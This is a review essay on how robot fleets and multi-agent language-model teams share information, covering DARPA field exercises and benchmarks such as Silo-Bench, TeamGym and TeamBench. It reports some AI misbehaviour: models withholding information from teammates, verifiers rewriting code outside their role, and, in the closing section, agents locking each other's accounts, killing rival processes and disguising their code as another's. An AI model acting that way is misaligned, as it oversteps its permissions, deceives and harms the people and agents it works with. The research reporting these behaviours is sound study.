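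According to *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), every vehicle in this fleet reported its position, condition and discoveries over a mobile-phone network to a central program, the dispatcher. One human commander saw the whole fleet in a virtual-reality headset and gave orders, such as to survey a particular building. Unless the commander named the vehicles, the dispatcher chose the nearest free ones with the right equipment. Surveying a building required five drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.

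Each vehicle needed very little of this information. It had its own task, planned its own path, and received other vehicles' positions from the dispatcher so that it could avoid them. In terms of the Bath lists, it had one manager (the dispatcher), no subordinates, and contacts it could reach only through that manager. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), who built the Northrop Grumman system, point out in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that two neighbouring drones could exchange positions only if both had a working link to the base station, so losing the link made collisions more likely.

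Adams and her co-authors answer yes to the question in their title. They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and only about 3 per cent of the 12,181 estimates crossed the threshold for overload. I take this as good evidence that an expert can do the job, but it doesn't show much beyond that.

 

There were only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the figures for visual workload came from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Some of the hundred vehicles were simulated. On 16 November, the best-documented day, the team set out 91 real vehicles and used 74 of them. The commander reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles, which could not obstruct one another.

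At the same exercise, Taranta and colleagues had one operator control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. A standard estimate of how many robots one person can handle is

(time a robot can run unattended + time it needs from the operator) ÷ time it needs from the operator

One person can manage ten robots if each runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, which is consistent with the eight to twelve that earlier researchers found. If one person managed 174 robots this way, each would have to run alone for almost three hours between its minutes of attention. The operator instead sketched orders for whole groups on a map. This left little time to follow individual robots, so a second person, the "health engineer", watched the network and the condition of each machine, while a third made the overall plan.

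### Gaps in the central picture

The Raytheon-led team's radio needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so the team regularly lost track of vehicles behind buildings. At times, information on all the vehicles was out of date. "We were flying blind," said one commander, who recalled reports arriving at least half a minute late. The team kept giving orders, knowing that neither the display nor the dispatcher had the vehicles' true positions.

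The worst case came on 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles an hour. Network faults had already taken up most of the first hour and a half, because every restart of the network meant restarting the dispatcher and all the vehicles. When the drones launched at 13:31, a single fault kept the display from receiving reports from any vehicle. Drones of an older model began to fall from the sky almost at once. Only the commander could recall the vehicles, and the commander could not order the rest of that model home until the reports came back, about six minutes after the launch.

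On 16 November the network ran without an outage, but the commander's workload still peaked while the commander was trying to find out which returning drones had finished their tasks and which had been hit by a simulated enemy. Both kinds flew home, much as the scout in Kaminka and Tambe's helicopter team flew on whether or not it had seen the waypoint. The display did mark each disabled vehicle, so the commander probably needed a summary more than extra data.

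On 18 November the two teams put 321 real vehicles into the town together and shared their reports. The Raytheon-led team's display showed where the other team's vehicles were but not what they were doing, and showed every battery as either full or empty. The extra reports also slowed the display. One commander said they had largely ignored the other team. This did no harm because DARPA had given each team its own half of the town, which did more to coordinate them than the shared data did.

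### Batteries and replacements

The ground robots' batteries lasted through even the longest shifts of three and a half hours, but a drone could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. Brown and Adams report that a drone flew back to its launch point when its charge fell to a set level. A drone that could not find a clear path hovered and tried again, and if its charge fell to that level before it found one, it returned without having done anything useful.

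A set level works in a town 350 metres long. Over a larger region, a vehicle should turn back when its charge falls to

distance to the charger × charge used per kilometre + safety margin

If field vehicle 7 is two kilometres from its charging point, uses 4 per cent of its battery per kilometre and keeps 5 per cent in reserve, it must leave to recharge when 13 per cent remains. With 18 per cent left, it can use 5 per cent to search nearby.

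The dispatcher found replacements in two ways. A drone on a task that could not be interrupted, such as watching a door, requested a replacement and stayed until it arrived. A drone on a task that could wait returned it to the dispatcher and left, and the dispatcher then sent another drone. Both methods need a link to the dispatcher, and neither handles a drone that crashes behind a building.

People changed the batteries by hand, in batches, once most of the drones had landed. On 16 November they did this at about 10:15 and 10:50, 35 minutes apart. Suppose each drone flies once per 35-minute cycle, for 15 minutes, and spends two minutes travelling each way, which leaves 11 minutes of work. Keeping one camera over one place then takes four drones, so the 81 drones laid out that day could have covered about 20 places. If someone changed each battery within five minutes of landing, two drones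 per place would be enough. The fleet's reserve therefore depends as much on turnaround time as on the charge left in the drones that are flying.

Seventeen of the 91 real vehicles never left the launch area that day. Most of the drones that left returned within 15 minutes because they had finished, run low on power or met a simulated enemy. Vehicles also blocked one another's paths, though 195 of the blockages lasted less than 30 seconds. On the afternoon of 18 November, the Raytheon-led team sent out only 110 of its 190 vehicles (140 real and 50 simulated), as its network repeatedly failed. Neither paper breaks down the missing vehicles by cause.

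The commander also had trouble keeping count. The longest overload on 16 November lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed batteries. Of the three levels of reserve, the display covered the individual vehicle well, since each drone's icon showed its charge, but the commander had to add up the group's reserve.

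Northrop Grumman's team tested a trailer called the Hive, which stored drones, charged them and launched them from two pads on its roof. It completed the full cycle without anyone changing a battery. With only two pads, it suits a steady flow of flights better than a mass launch, in which drones would have to queue.

### Passing on tasks and roles

Northrop Grumman's robots bid for tasks and could message one another directly. The team had started with fixed Wi-Fi stations, but concrete buildings created large dead zones, so it switched to a mesh network in which each robot could relay messages for others. A partner company, Heron Systems, then added auctions without a central auctioneer. A robot out of touch with the control station could still take on a task if it could reach another robot that was in touch. This resembles the travelling role tokens in the simulations.

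Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Coordinating Tactical Teams of Autonomous Machines* describes a hypothetical case that is harder than replacing one drone, which changes only one vehicle's job. One team of robots searches a disaster site while another keeps watch from a distance, and the two swap roles as the danger moves. Planning this is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Six robots that can each be in any of 20 places have 64 million possible arrangements.

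The laboratory's method represents the site as a network of places and routes and gives each route a penalty that depends on the current situation. The penalty for crossing a square might be lower, for example, while a teammate is watching it. The planner treats these changing penalties as constraints in one optimisation problem, so it does not have to search every arrangement. The researchers ran the method in simulation and showed it on real robots at an exercise in Texas, but the laboratory does not report the number of robots or any results. The method also covers only the choice of roles, not how a robot behind a ridge would find out that it has become the lookout.

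### Losing contact underground

Rock blocks radio signals far more than buildings do, so teams in the Subterranean Challenge had to plan for periods without communication. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), by the Australian team CSIRO Data61, reports that single robots and small groups lost contact with the base station for up to ten minutes.

 

The simplest option for a robot that loses contact is to carry on with its last known plan. An OFFSET vehicle could do this because it planned its path on board, and inside a building it had to. The longer a robot carries on, though, the greater the risk of losing its discoveries, which are stored nowhere else. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes Team CoSTAR's ten-minute limit. A robot that is out of the base station's range for longer than that retraces its steps until it regains contact.

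Suppose the team agrees in advance that a robot will walk straight on for ten minutes past the edge of radio range and then turn back at the same speed. The robot needs another ten minutes to return to the edge, so the base station may hear nothing for 20 minutes. Until then, the base station cannot tell a robot that has found a survivor from one that has fallen down a shaft. If the silence lasts longer, anyone who knows the rule has good reason to suspect trouble, even without a message.

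Robots can also go to an agreed meeting point. In the OFFSET launch area, for example, each drone returned to its own spot, so the crew knew where to find it. This caused congestion over the launch area.

Relays reduce the need for robots to turn back. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how rival teams built theirs. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB combined Wi-Fi for short distances, a mesh network for medium ones and droppable radio modules for long ones. Team MARBLE used a mesh network that favoured quick reconnection. In one OFFSET exercise, software from the company SoarTech parked some robots inside a building as relays, which kept the others in touch but took the parked robots out of the search.

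### Merging records afterwards

When robots meet again, each may hold data that the other lacks. In the CSIRO team's system, which *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* calls Mule, every robot regularly broadcasts a list of the data it holds, and nearby robots request whatever they are missing. If one robot has pieces 1 to 40 of a tunnel map and another has pieces 1 to 25, the second requests only pieces 26 to 40. The base station shares data in the same way, so a robot that has just started up can collect what the others have already found. Besides maps, the robots exchange information about their intentions, their status and the objects they have located. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes how Team MARBLE's robots also reduce the data they send, by sending the differences between maps instead of whole maps.

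Two robots' maps of the same tunnel may still disagree, because each robot's estimate of its own position drifts. *CERBERUS* (2022) explains how the eventual winners of the challenge merged their robots' maps and adjusted the combined map to make it consistent. Their robots recorded each object's position relative to the robot that saw it, so correcting that robot's path could also correct the object's position.

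Maps are easier to merge than claims on tasks because tunnels don't move. Two robots that were out of contact may both have searched the same passage, and merging their records can't recover the lost time. Sharing intentions before they separate is a better way to avoid this duplication.

### Help from people

People filled many of the gaps in the robots' situation awareness. DARPA allowed each underground team one human supervisor, and Team MARBLE at first planned for that person to do very little. During the first underground event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations. The team later added controls for steering robots by joystick and setting their goals by hand. At Fort Campbell, Northrop Grumman's operator drew no-go zones around trees that were missing from the map, and eight or nine support staff helped launch and recover the vehicles.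 Both people and robots contribute to a good result in such a trial, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Field trials are also rarely repeated. Adams and colleagues collected data in 12 shifts, but rain forced four into a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The plans, vehicles and weather changed between shifts, so the trials cannot isolate the effect of giving vehicles more or less information. Brown and Adams partly made up for this by running the 16 November plan 20 times in a simulator. The simulated blockages matched the real ones well over time, with a correlation of 0.82, although no enemies could disable the simulated drones. This comparison is a useful check on the simulated traffic, but it doesn't cover the information the vehicles had.

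The central stations make that question especially hard to answer. The Raytheon-led team's logs contain what reached the dispatcher, so they have the least data for periods when vehicles were out of contact and relying on their local views. The logs for 17 November show no drones in flight between 13:31 and 13:36, although some were falling from the sky during those minutes.

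## Experiments with language-model agents: who knows what

Experiments with language-model agents avoid the gaps in the OFFSET logs, because the researcher decides which agent starts with which fact and software records every message. The researcher can also rerun the same problem with a single agent that has all the facts, to measure how much performance drops when the facts are divided among several agents.

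### Hidden profiles

Psychologists devised the basic design of these experiments to study people. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose a student president. Each member received some facts about the candidates that everyone had and some that the others lacked. The common facts favoured a weaker candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling the rest. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) reports that later research found that people mention and repeat facts several members already know more than facts only one member knows, and that groups with a hidden profile choose correctly less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

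Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such problems for language-model agents. In one of them, four agents must choose between evacuating people to North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

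- Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge to West City.
- Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

No single fact rules out a destination. The first two together mean that the bridge will soon flood, and the other two suggest that fire has closed the way to the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road. Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ.

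The researchers first gave three problems to groups of people and to teams using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Discussion raised the people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent. When given all the facts at the start, people scored 60.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 was therefore better than people at solving the problems alone but worse at solving them as a team.

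Across all 65 problems and 15 models, teams averaged 30.1 per cent, and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The best team used Gemini-2.5-Pro and scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for the same model working alone with all the facts. Models that scored well alone did not reliably score well in teams.

Larger teams gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the researchers wrote only five new problems for each team size above four, and teams of six did better than teams of five. Instructing one agent to disagree roughly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams, to 49.2 per cent, but cut that of Gemini-2.5-Flash teams from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

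### Silo-Bench: up to a hundred agents

Hidden profiles need little calculation once the facts are together. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, set tasks in which agents must also compute something from scattered data. There are 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels:

- **Level I.** One agent can collect a short result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number anywhere in the team.
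- **Level II.** Each agent depends mainly on its neighbours in a line.
- **Level III.** Any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting one long list that the whole team holds in pieces.

The researchers ran every task with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, which communicated by direct messages, by broadcasts or through shared files. Across three models, this came to 1,620 runs. Each agent's instructions included the team size and a warning that no single agent had enough information. Each run lasted at most 100 rounds. All agents acted at once in each round, and a message sent in one round arrived in the next. No messages were lost, so the two generals' problem did not arise.

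A Level II task called prefix sum is small enough to work by hand. Each agent holds part of a long row of numbers and must give the running total at every position in its part. Suppose there are four agents with three numbers each.

| Agent | Its numbers | Running totals of its own numbers | Sum of all earlier agents' numbers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 4 | 3, 4, 8 | 0 | 3, 4, 8 |
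| 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 6, 15 | 8 | 9, 14, 23 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 5 | 2, 8, 13 | 23 | 25, 31, 36 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 8 | 3, 8, 16 | 36 | 39, 44, 52 |

Each agent needs one number from outside. Passing totals along a chain uses the fewest messages. Agent 0 sends 8 to agent 1, which adds its own 15 and sends 23 to agent 2. Agent 2 then sends 36 to agent 3. This takes three messages. With 100 agents it takes 99, but the last agent doesn't receive its number until round 100, the final round allowed. Every agent can instead send its own total to all later agents at the start. A hundred agents then need 4,950 messages, but all of them can answer in the second round.

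Agent 2 might receive 15, agent 1's own total, and mistake it for the sum of all the earlier numbers. It would then submit 17, 23, 28 without noticing that it has heard nothing from agent 0. Or it might have both totals, 8 and 15, and add them incorrectly to get 22. The submitted answer alone doesn't show whether the agent was wrong about its teammates or about the arithmetic, so someone has to read the messages.

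DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, scored 84 per cent on this task with broadcasts, 80 per cent with direct messages and 43 per cent with shared files. Its average over all tasks was 36.9 per cent, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B at 16.9 and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B at 8.2. These figures seem to be the average share of agents with the right answer, because pass-or-fail scoring with one run at each of six team sizes would give only multiples of a sixth.

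| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 55.3% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0% |

The table shows how successful DeepSeek-V3.1 was. In a team of 100, its agents sent 0.14 messages per possible sender-receiver pair, or about 14 per agent, only slightly more than the 11 per agent in a team of ten. Sending few extra messages per agent as the team grew was an advantage in the drone simulations, where most drones had no use for one another's reports. On Level III, every agent may need data from all the others, so 14 messages per agent accomplish little unless the team organises them well.

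To separate the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of the task, Liu and colleagues also gave the complete data to one agent. They define the relative coordination cost as

1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

On Level III, with the amount of data that ten agents would hold, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 60 per cent of the time alone and 9 per cent as a team, a relative drop of 85 per cent (1 − 9/60). The drop was only 15 per cent for two agents on Level I, but 100 per cent for 50 or more agents on Level III.

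Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coordination rather than task difficulty, but this is only partly right for the largest teams, because the tasks also get harder as the amount of data grows with the team. Even on Level I, the single agent's success rate fell from 96.7 per cent with two agents' data to 20 per cent with a hundred agents' data. The team of 100 succeeded 10 per cent of the time, so coordination halved a success rate that was already low.

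The shared files worked less well than direct messages for all three models, but better than broadcasts for two of them. An agent with everything in one place still has to work out which files to read and when they are complete. *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (2026) found that success drops sharply as teams grow. It also reports large gains when agents first exchange descriptions of what each one holds, then check the result before making a single final submission.

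Silo-Bench tested three open-weight models from 2025 and left out closed models partly because of cost, so its scores are a poor guide to what a team of current models could do.

### Whether newer models close the gap

TeamGym is one of two benchmarks from October 2026. Park and colleagues built its problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. They reduced each problem to the facts needed to answer it, so that removing any one leaves the answer open. In a payroll tax problem, for example, one agent knows that George received $5,012, and others know the remaining payments and rules. A coordinator questions one agent per round and then decides.

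The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 341 problems. Success was 22.9 percentage points lower on average when the facts were spread over a team than when one agent had them all. Having to find the facts in source documents lowered the teams' success by nearly as much again. Both gaps appeared in all four fields, though their size varied between models and fields.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what helps agents that each see only part of a situation. Pairs answer questions using evidence split between them, groups of five arrange a meeting, and teams of four to eight collect resources on a map. In the meeting task, each agent sees only its own calendar, and the group must find a 20-minute slot that suits everyone. The researchers compared free conversation with two additions: a structured memory of free times and rejected proposals, and fixed stages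 for searching, proposing and voting.

| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and fixed stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

Organised notes helped three of the four models a great deal, and an agreed procedure helped all of them. On the map, agents that first decided whether to send a message, and to whom, scored 2 to 7 points more than agents that wrote to random teammates, and used about a third fewer text tokens. But the models are small or older, and the main comparisons don't include an agent that sees everything, so MASBench is better evidence about remedies than about the gap.

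*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tests some newer models in a bomb-disposal game for three agents. One agent can see the bomb but can't hear, another has the manual but can only gesture, and the third can cut the wires but can't see. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90 per cent of the puzzles when one agent had all the information and abilities, but 41 per cent as a team of three. Across seven models, team success ranged from 20 per cent for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash. The Qwen model ran without its extended reasoning mode, and its success rate rose to 59.7 per cent with that mode on, so better individual reasoning can greatly improve a team's performance.

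Newer models can evidently do well in small teams, but some still show the gap. The three experiments use different tasks, so their gaps don't form a trend. The bomb game also leaves out the most capable models of its time. MASBench goes up to eight agents and the bomb game up to three, so neither shows whether 50 current models would still score zero on Level III.

### Finding out what teammates can do

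An agent that doesn't know who holds a fact can ask its peers and learn from their answers whom to ask next time. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested this with only two peers. In each of 50 rounds, one agent passed an arithmetic question to peer A or peer B. A was right 60 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, but the agent saw only their records so far.

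Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did this 30 times. They typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that peer was B. Early results are a weak basis for choosing a peer, because if the agent tries each one once, there is a 30 per cent chance that only A is right and a 20 per cent chance that only B is.

A standard algorithm called upper confidence bound avoids settling too early by giving credit to peers that it has seldom tried. In its usual form, it picks the peer with the highest value of

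success rate so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often it has chosen that peer. Suppose that after ten rounds A has been right in five of eight attempts and B has failed twice. A scores 0.63 + 0.76 = 1.39, and B scores 0 + 1.52. The algorithm tries B again, because two failures are little evidence.

The models' poor results in the two-peer test matter less than they seem to. Fifty rounds are too few to tell 60 per cent accuracy from 50 per cent reliably, and an agent that always chose B would lose only five correct answers on average. A second experiment is more worrying for large teams. Ten Qwen2.5-7B agents each held different passages of text, and the holder of the relevant passage changed from question to question, so no single peer remained the best choice for long. The agents still concentrated on one peer, even when told to balance trying new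 peers against using good ones, and did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

In a mixed team answering hard science questions, GPT-5 chose the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi and colleagues got better results from a variant of the upper-confidence algorithm that also considers how much a peer's answer differs from the agent's own. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a "transactive memory", a stored record of what the team has learned about who knows what, which the system uses to divide up work. This resembles the "meta-SA" of the frigate study, except that software keeps the record, so agents don't have to work it out from conversation.

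### Missing awareness or poor reasoning

These failures have two possible explanations. Agents may not realise what their teammates know or need, so the decisive fact never reaches the agent that could use it. Alternatively, the fact may reach that agent, but the agent reasons badly with it.

The clearest test comes from the hidden-profile experiments. On 18 problems, the researchers made every agent state all its facts in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2, so the agents could combine the facts well once they had them. In a milder procedure, each agent offered one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then summed up the evidence before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80 per cent without revealing to the agents that their facts differed.

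This is strong evidence for missing awareness on problems of this kind, but the way the researchers chose the problems makes reasoning look easier than it is. They kept a computer-generated problem only if GPT-4.1, given all the facts, could solve it at least 80 per cent of the time. Most of the collection therefore excludes problems that GPT-4.1 would get wrong through poor reasoning.

Silo-Bench has no such filter, and Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88 per cent for partial correctness on Level I but only 62 per cent for exact answers. Missing information could also produce this gap, because partial correctness on Level I means being close to the right answer, and an agent that has heard from only 95 of 100 teammates can be close.

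Their classification of message logs is better evidence, and it supports both explanations. Roughly half of about 300 runs failed. In 112 runs an agent submitted before it had heard from enough teammates, and in 86 an agent had all the data but computed the wrong answer. In 90 the agents submitted different answers. Many runs had more than one of these faults. One agent in a team of 100 submitted a checksum after receiving data from only 28 agents, although its instructions gave the size of the team. Running out of context is an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek-V3.1 used 7.5 per cent of its available context on average.

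TeamGym separates the two explanations by editing finished conversations. Park and colleagues added correct inferences from facts already in the conversation, then had a model decide again. If the models had combined those facts properly themselves, the additions would have made no difference. Success rose by 15 to 18 points when the same Qwen3 model decided, but by only 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. Poor reasoning therefore caused part of the loss, and a smaller part for the stronger model.

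In another test, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to work in teams, then mixed and matched conversations and decision-makers from before and after training. Conversations from the trained model raised scores by about seven points, while using the trained model as the decision-maker made no significant difference. The improvement here came from communication, but the teams may also have had problems that the training did not fix.

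Results from the bomb game suggest that as models improve and teams communicate facts more reliably, a larger share of their failures comes from drawing the wrong conclusions from those facts. Language models classified the game's 771 failures, and a person reviewed the cases where they disagreed. About 60 per cent were failures of communication, such as never agreeing on what a gesture meant, and about 25 per cent were failures of reasoning. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most successful model, 30 per cent were failures of communication and 60 per cent were failures of reasoning.

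An agent may know what its teammates need and still not share it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an environment where agents lose nothing by helping and are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result and the weaker o3-mini 50 per cent. By automating one side of the communication, the researchers found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by keeping it. Better awareness of teammates would not be enough to make these models share what they know.

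Making every agent state everything it knows works with four agents and eleven facts, but it is a poor solution for large teams. In TeamGym's tax problems, agents that had long source documents but no decisive fact sent messages anyway. When the researchers deleted those messages, the success rate rose from 21.2 to 68.9 per cent. The researchers can't tell whether the length or the content of the messages caused the harm.

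Another remedy, which takes less text, is to tell agents what kinds of facts their teammates hold. In TeamGym's finance problems, the coordinator did especially badly when one agent held nearly all the facts, because it asked narrow questions and learned only some of them. The researchers then added labels for the kinds of facts each agent held, with an instruction to report on every kind. The coordinator's extra disadvantage in these cases fell from 15.5 points to 5.9, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the instruction. In the rescue team, labels of ten text tokens each for the 1,111 vehicles would total about 11,000 tokens, a tenth of one full set of reports, and would seldom change.

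## Experiments with language-model agents: roles, goals and shared budgets

Telling agents what kinds of facts their teammates hold helps them find information, but it doesn't determine who gives orders, whose goal takes priority when two conflict, or who may spend a shared reserve. Researchers have varied all three in experiments since late 2025 and disagree about whether a team needs a leader.

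### Five ways to arrange the same agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and software combines their answers at the end. In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as peers. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also talk to one another. The researchers ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave each arrangement about the same total computation. The table gives the average success rate on five of the six sets and omits the hybrid team.

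| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

A financial question divides naturally among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the regulatory news, but a crafting task does not. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. A team with a lead agent assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although all three could already see the inventory. Communication between agents also used computation. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a team with a lead agent about 28, so a budget of 4,800 text tokens allowed roughly 670 per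 turn for the single agent and 170 for the team.

Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule is a reasonable first guess, but it has exceptions. In office work, the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and peers still improved on it. In the sixth set, command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, but adding a lead agent reduced that to 28 per cent.

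The statistical support is also weaker than the researchers suggest. All the data come from six sets of tasks, and once they allow for this, the term in their model that expresses the rule is no longer reliable. The term that stays reliable shows the more obvious result that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

The paper also reports that errors multiply 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a lead agent. Those figures are transcript-based estimates of the extra work that errors cause. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

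### Assigned and self-chosen work

Some parts of a job have to happen in order, which limits how much a bigger team can speed it up. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs running on several processors, gives the limit as

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

where p is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel and n is the number of agents. If p is 0.9, five agents can finish at most 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.18) = 3.6 times as fast as one. All 1,111 vehicles of the rescue team could finish only 9.9 times as fast. If just 1 per cent of the work had to happen in order, the limit for the rescue team would rise to about 92, so removing a few bottlenecks can be worth more than adding hundreds of vehicles.

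*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares this limit with the performance of teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming jobs. In the most parallel version, 18 of the jobs were independent, while in the most serial version 16 depended on one another. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the parallel jobs and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the parallel jobs, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash agents fell well short of the limit.

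The researchers assigned jobs in advance in half of the experiment and let the agents choose their own in the other half. The median speed-up was 1.36 for teams with assigned jobs and 0.88 for teams that chose their own, which means the latter were typically slower than one agent working alone. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and started jobs before the work they depended on was done. These teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the assigned teams, and spent more rounds sending messages without finishing anything.

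The drawback of fixed assignments was that an agent could not take over a slow teammate's job. The slowest agent in a round therefore typically finished 2.6 seconds behind the average, compared with 1.4 seconds in the self-organising teams. Both kinds of team could use many more tokens than a single agent. On the serial jobs, assigned teams used 5.8 times as many text tokens as a single agent for a speed-up of 1.13.

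This is good evidence that assigning jobs well helps a team, but it doesn't show that a lead agent would help. The researchers divided the jobs themselves and already knew which depended on which. A lead agent would have to use text tokens to work that out, and would sometimes get it wrong.

After dividing the work, a designer still has to decide which agents should talk to each other. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, ran the same ten agents as one group and as separate teams. In a test called ProgramLab, the better structure depended on the task and scored up to 13 percentage points higher than the other.

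The same researchers, from Northeastern and Stanford, tried three arrangements of GPT-6.1 Sol agents on 23 research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 8 (35 per cent), a team of four solved 13 (57 per cent), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78 per cent). Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle on one idea too early, so in the phased system they explore alternatives first, and a team then checks each promising answer. With so few problems, the exact gains are uncertain, though the difference between 8 and 18 is unlikely to be due to chance.

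### Roles that software enforces

Designers usually assign roles in a prompt, and nothing then stops one agent from doing another's job. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when operating-system permissions keep three roles separate. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change any files. An executor changes the files but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then accepts or rejects the result.

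Enforcing the roles made no clear difference to how often teams passed, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code only 72 times, compared with 256 times when roles were set only by prompt. This matters for situation awareness because a manager that reads only the role list would believe that a verifier was checking the work when the verifier was rewriting it.

The verifiers checked poorly, accepting 49 per cent of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, or 22 per cent if missing verdicts count as rejections. Requirements were also lost between the planner and the executor. The planners' messages contained 79 per cent of the critical terms in the requirements, but the executors' commands and their results contained only 24 per cent. The 24 per cent is a minimum, since an executor can act on a requirement without repeating its wording.

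Whether a team beat a single agent seemed to depend on how hard the task was. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, teams scored 16 points higher than a single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had done worst, but 7 to 10 points lower on the three easiest fifths. Part of this pattern may be an artefact of sorting the tasks by the single agent's scores. Even if the team and the single agent were equally good at every task, tasks where the single agent was unlucky would tend to land in the lowest fifth, making the team look better there, while tasks where it was lucky would tend to land in the highest, making the team look worse. The researchers could rule this out by sorting the tasks by one set of single-agent runs and comparing the team with another.

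Findings on the verifier also differ. In the Gemini test, removing it raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses TeamBench runs from six models, counting only complete passes, and finds that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points and removing the planner lowered it by 11 to 14. The two analyses use different models and measures, so both can be right. More importantly, in both analyses the full team did not do significantly better than a single agent that had all the requirements (36.0 against 31.1 per cent in the reanalysis). Separate roles are necessary when no agent may see and do everything, for instance for security, but these results give little reason to split a job that one agent could do alone.

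### Peers with different goals

The planner, executor and verifier have the same goal, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that interact as peers, with no clear hierarchy and sometimes with incompatible goals.

In the harshest experiment, three copies of one model, at first unaware of each other, each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a competitor's.

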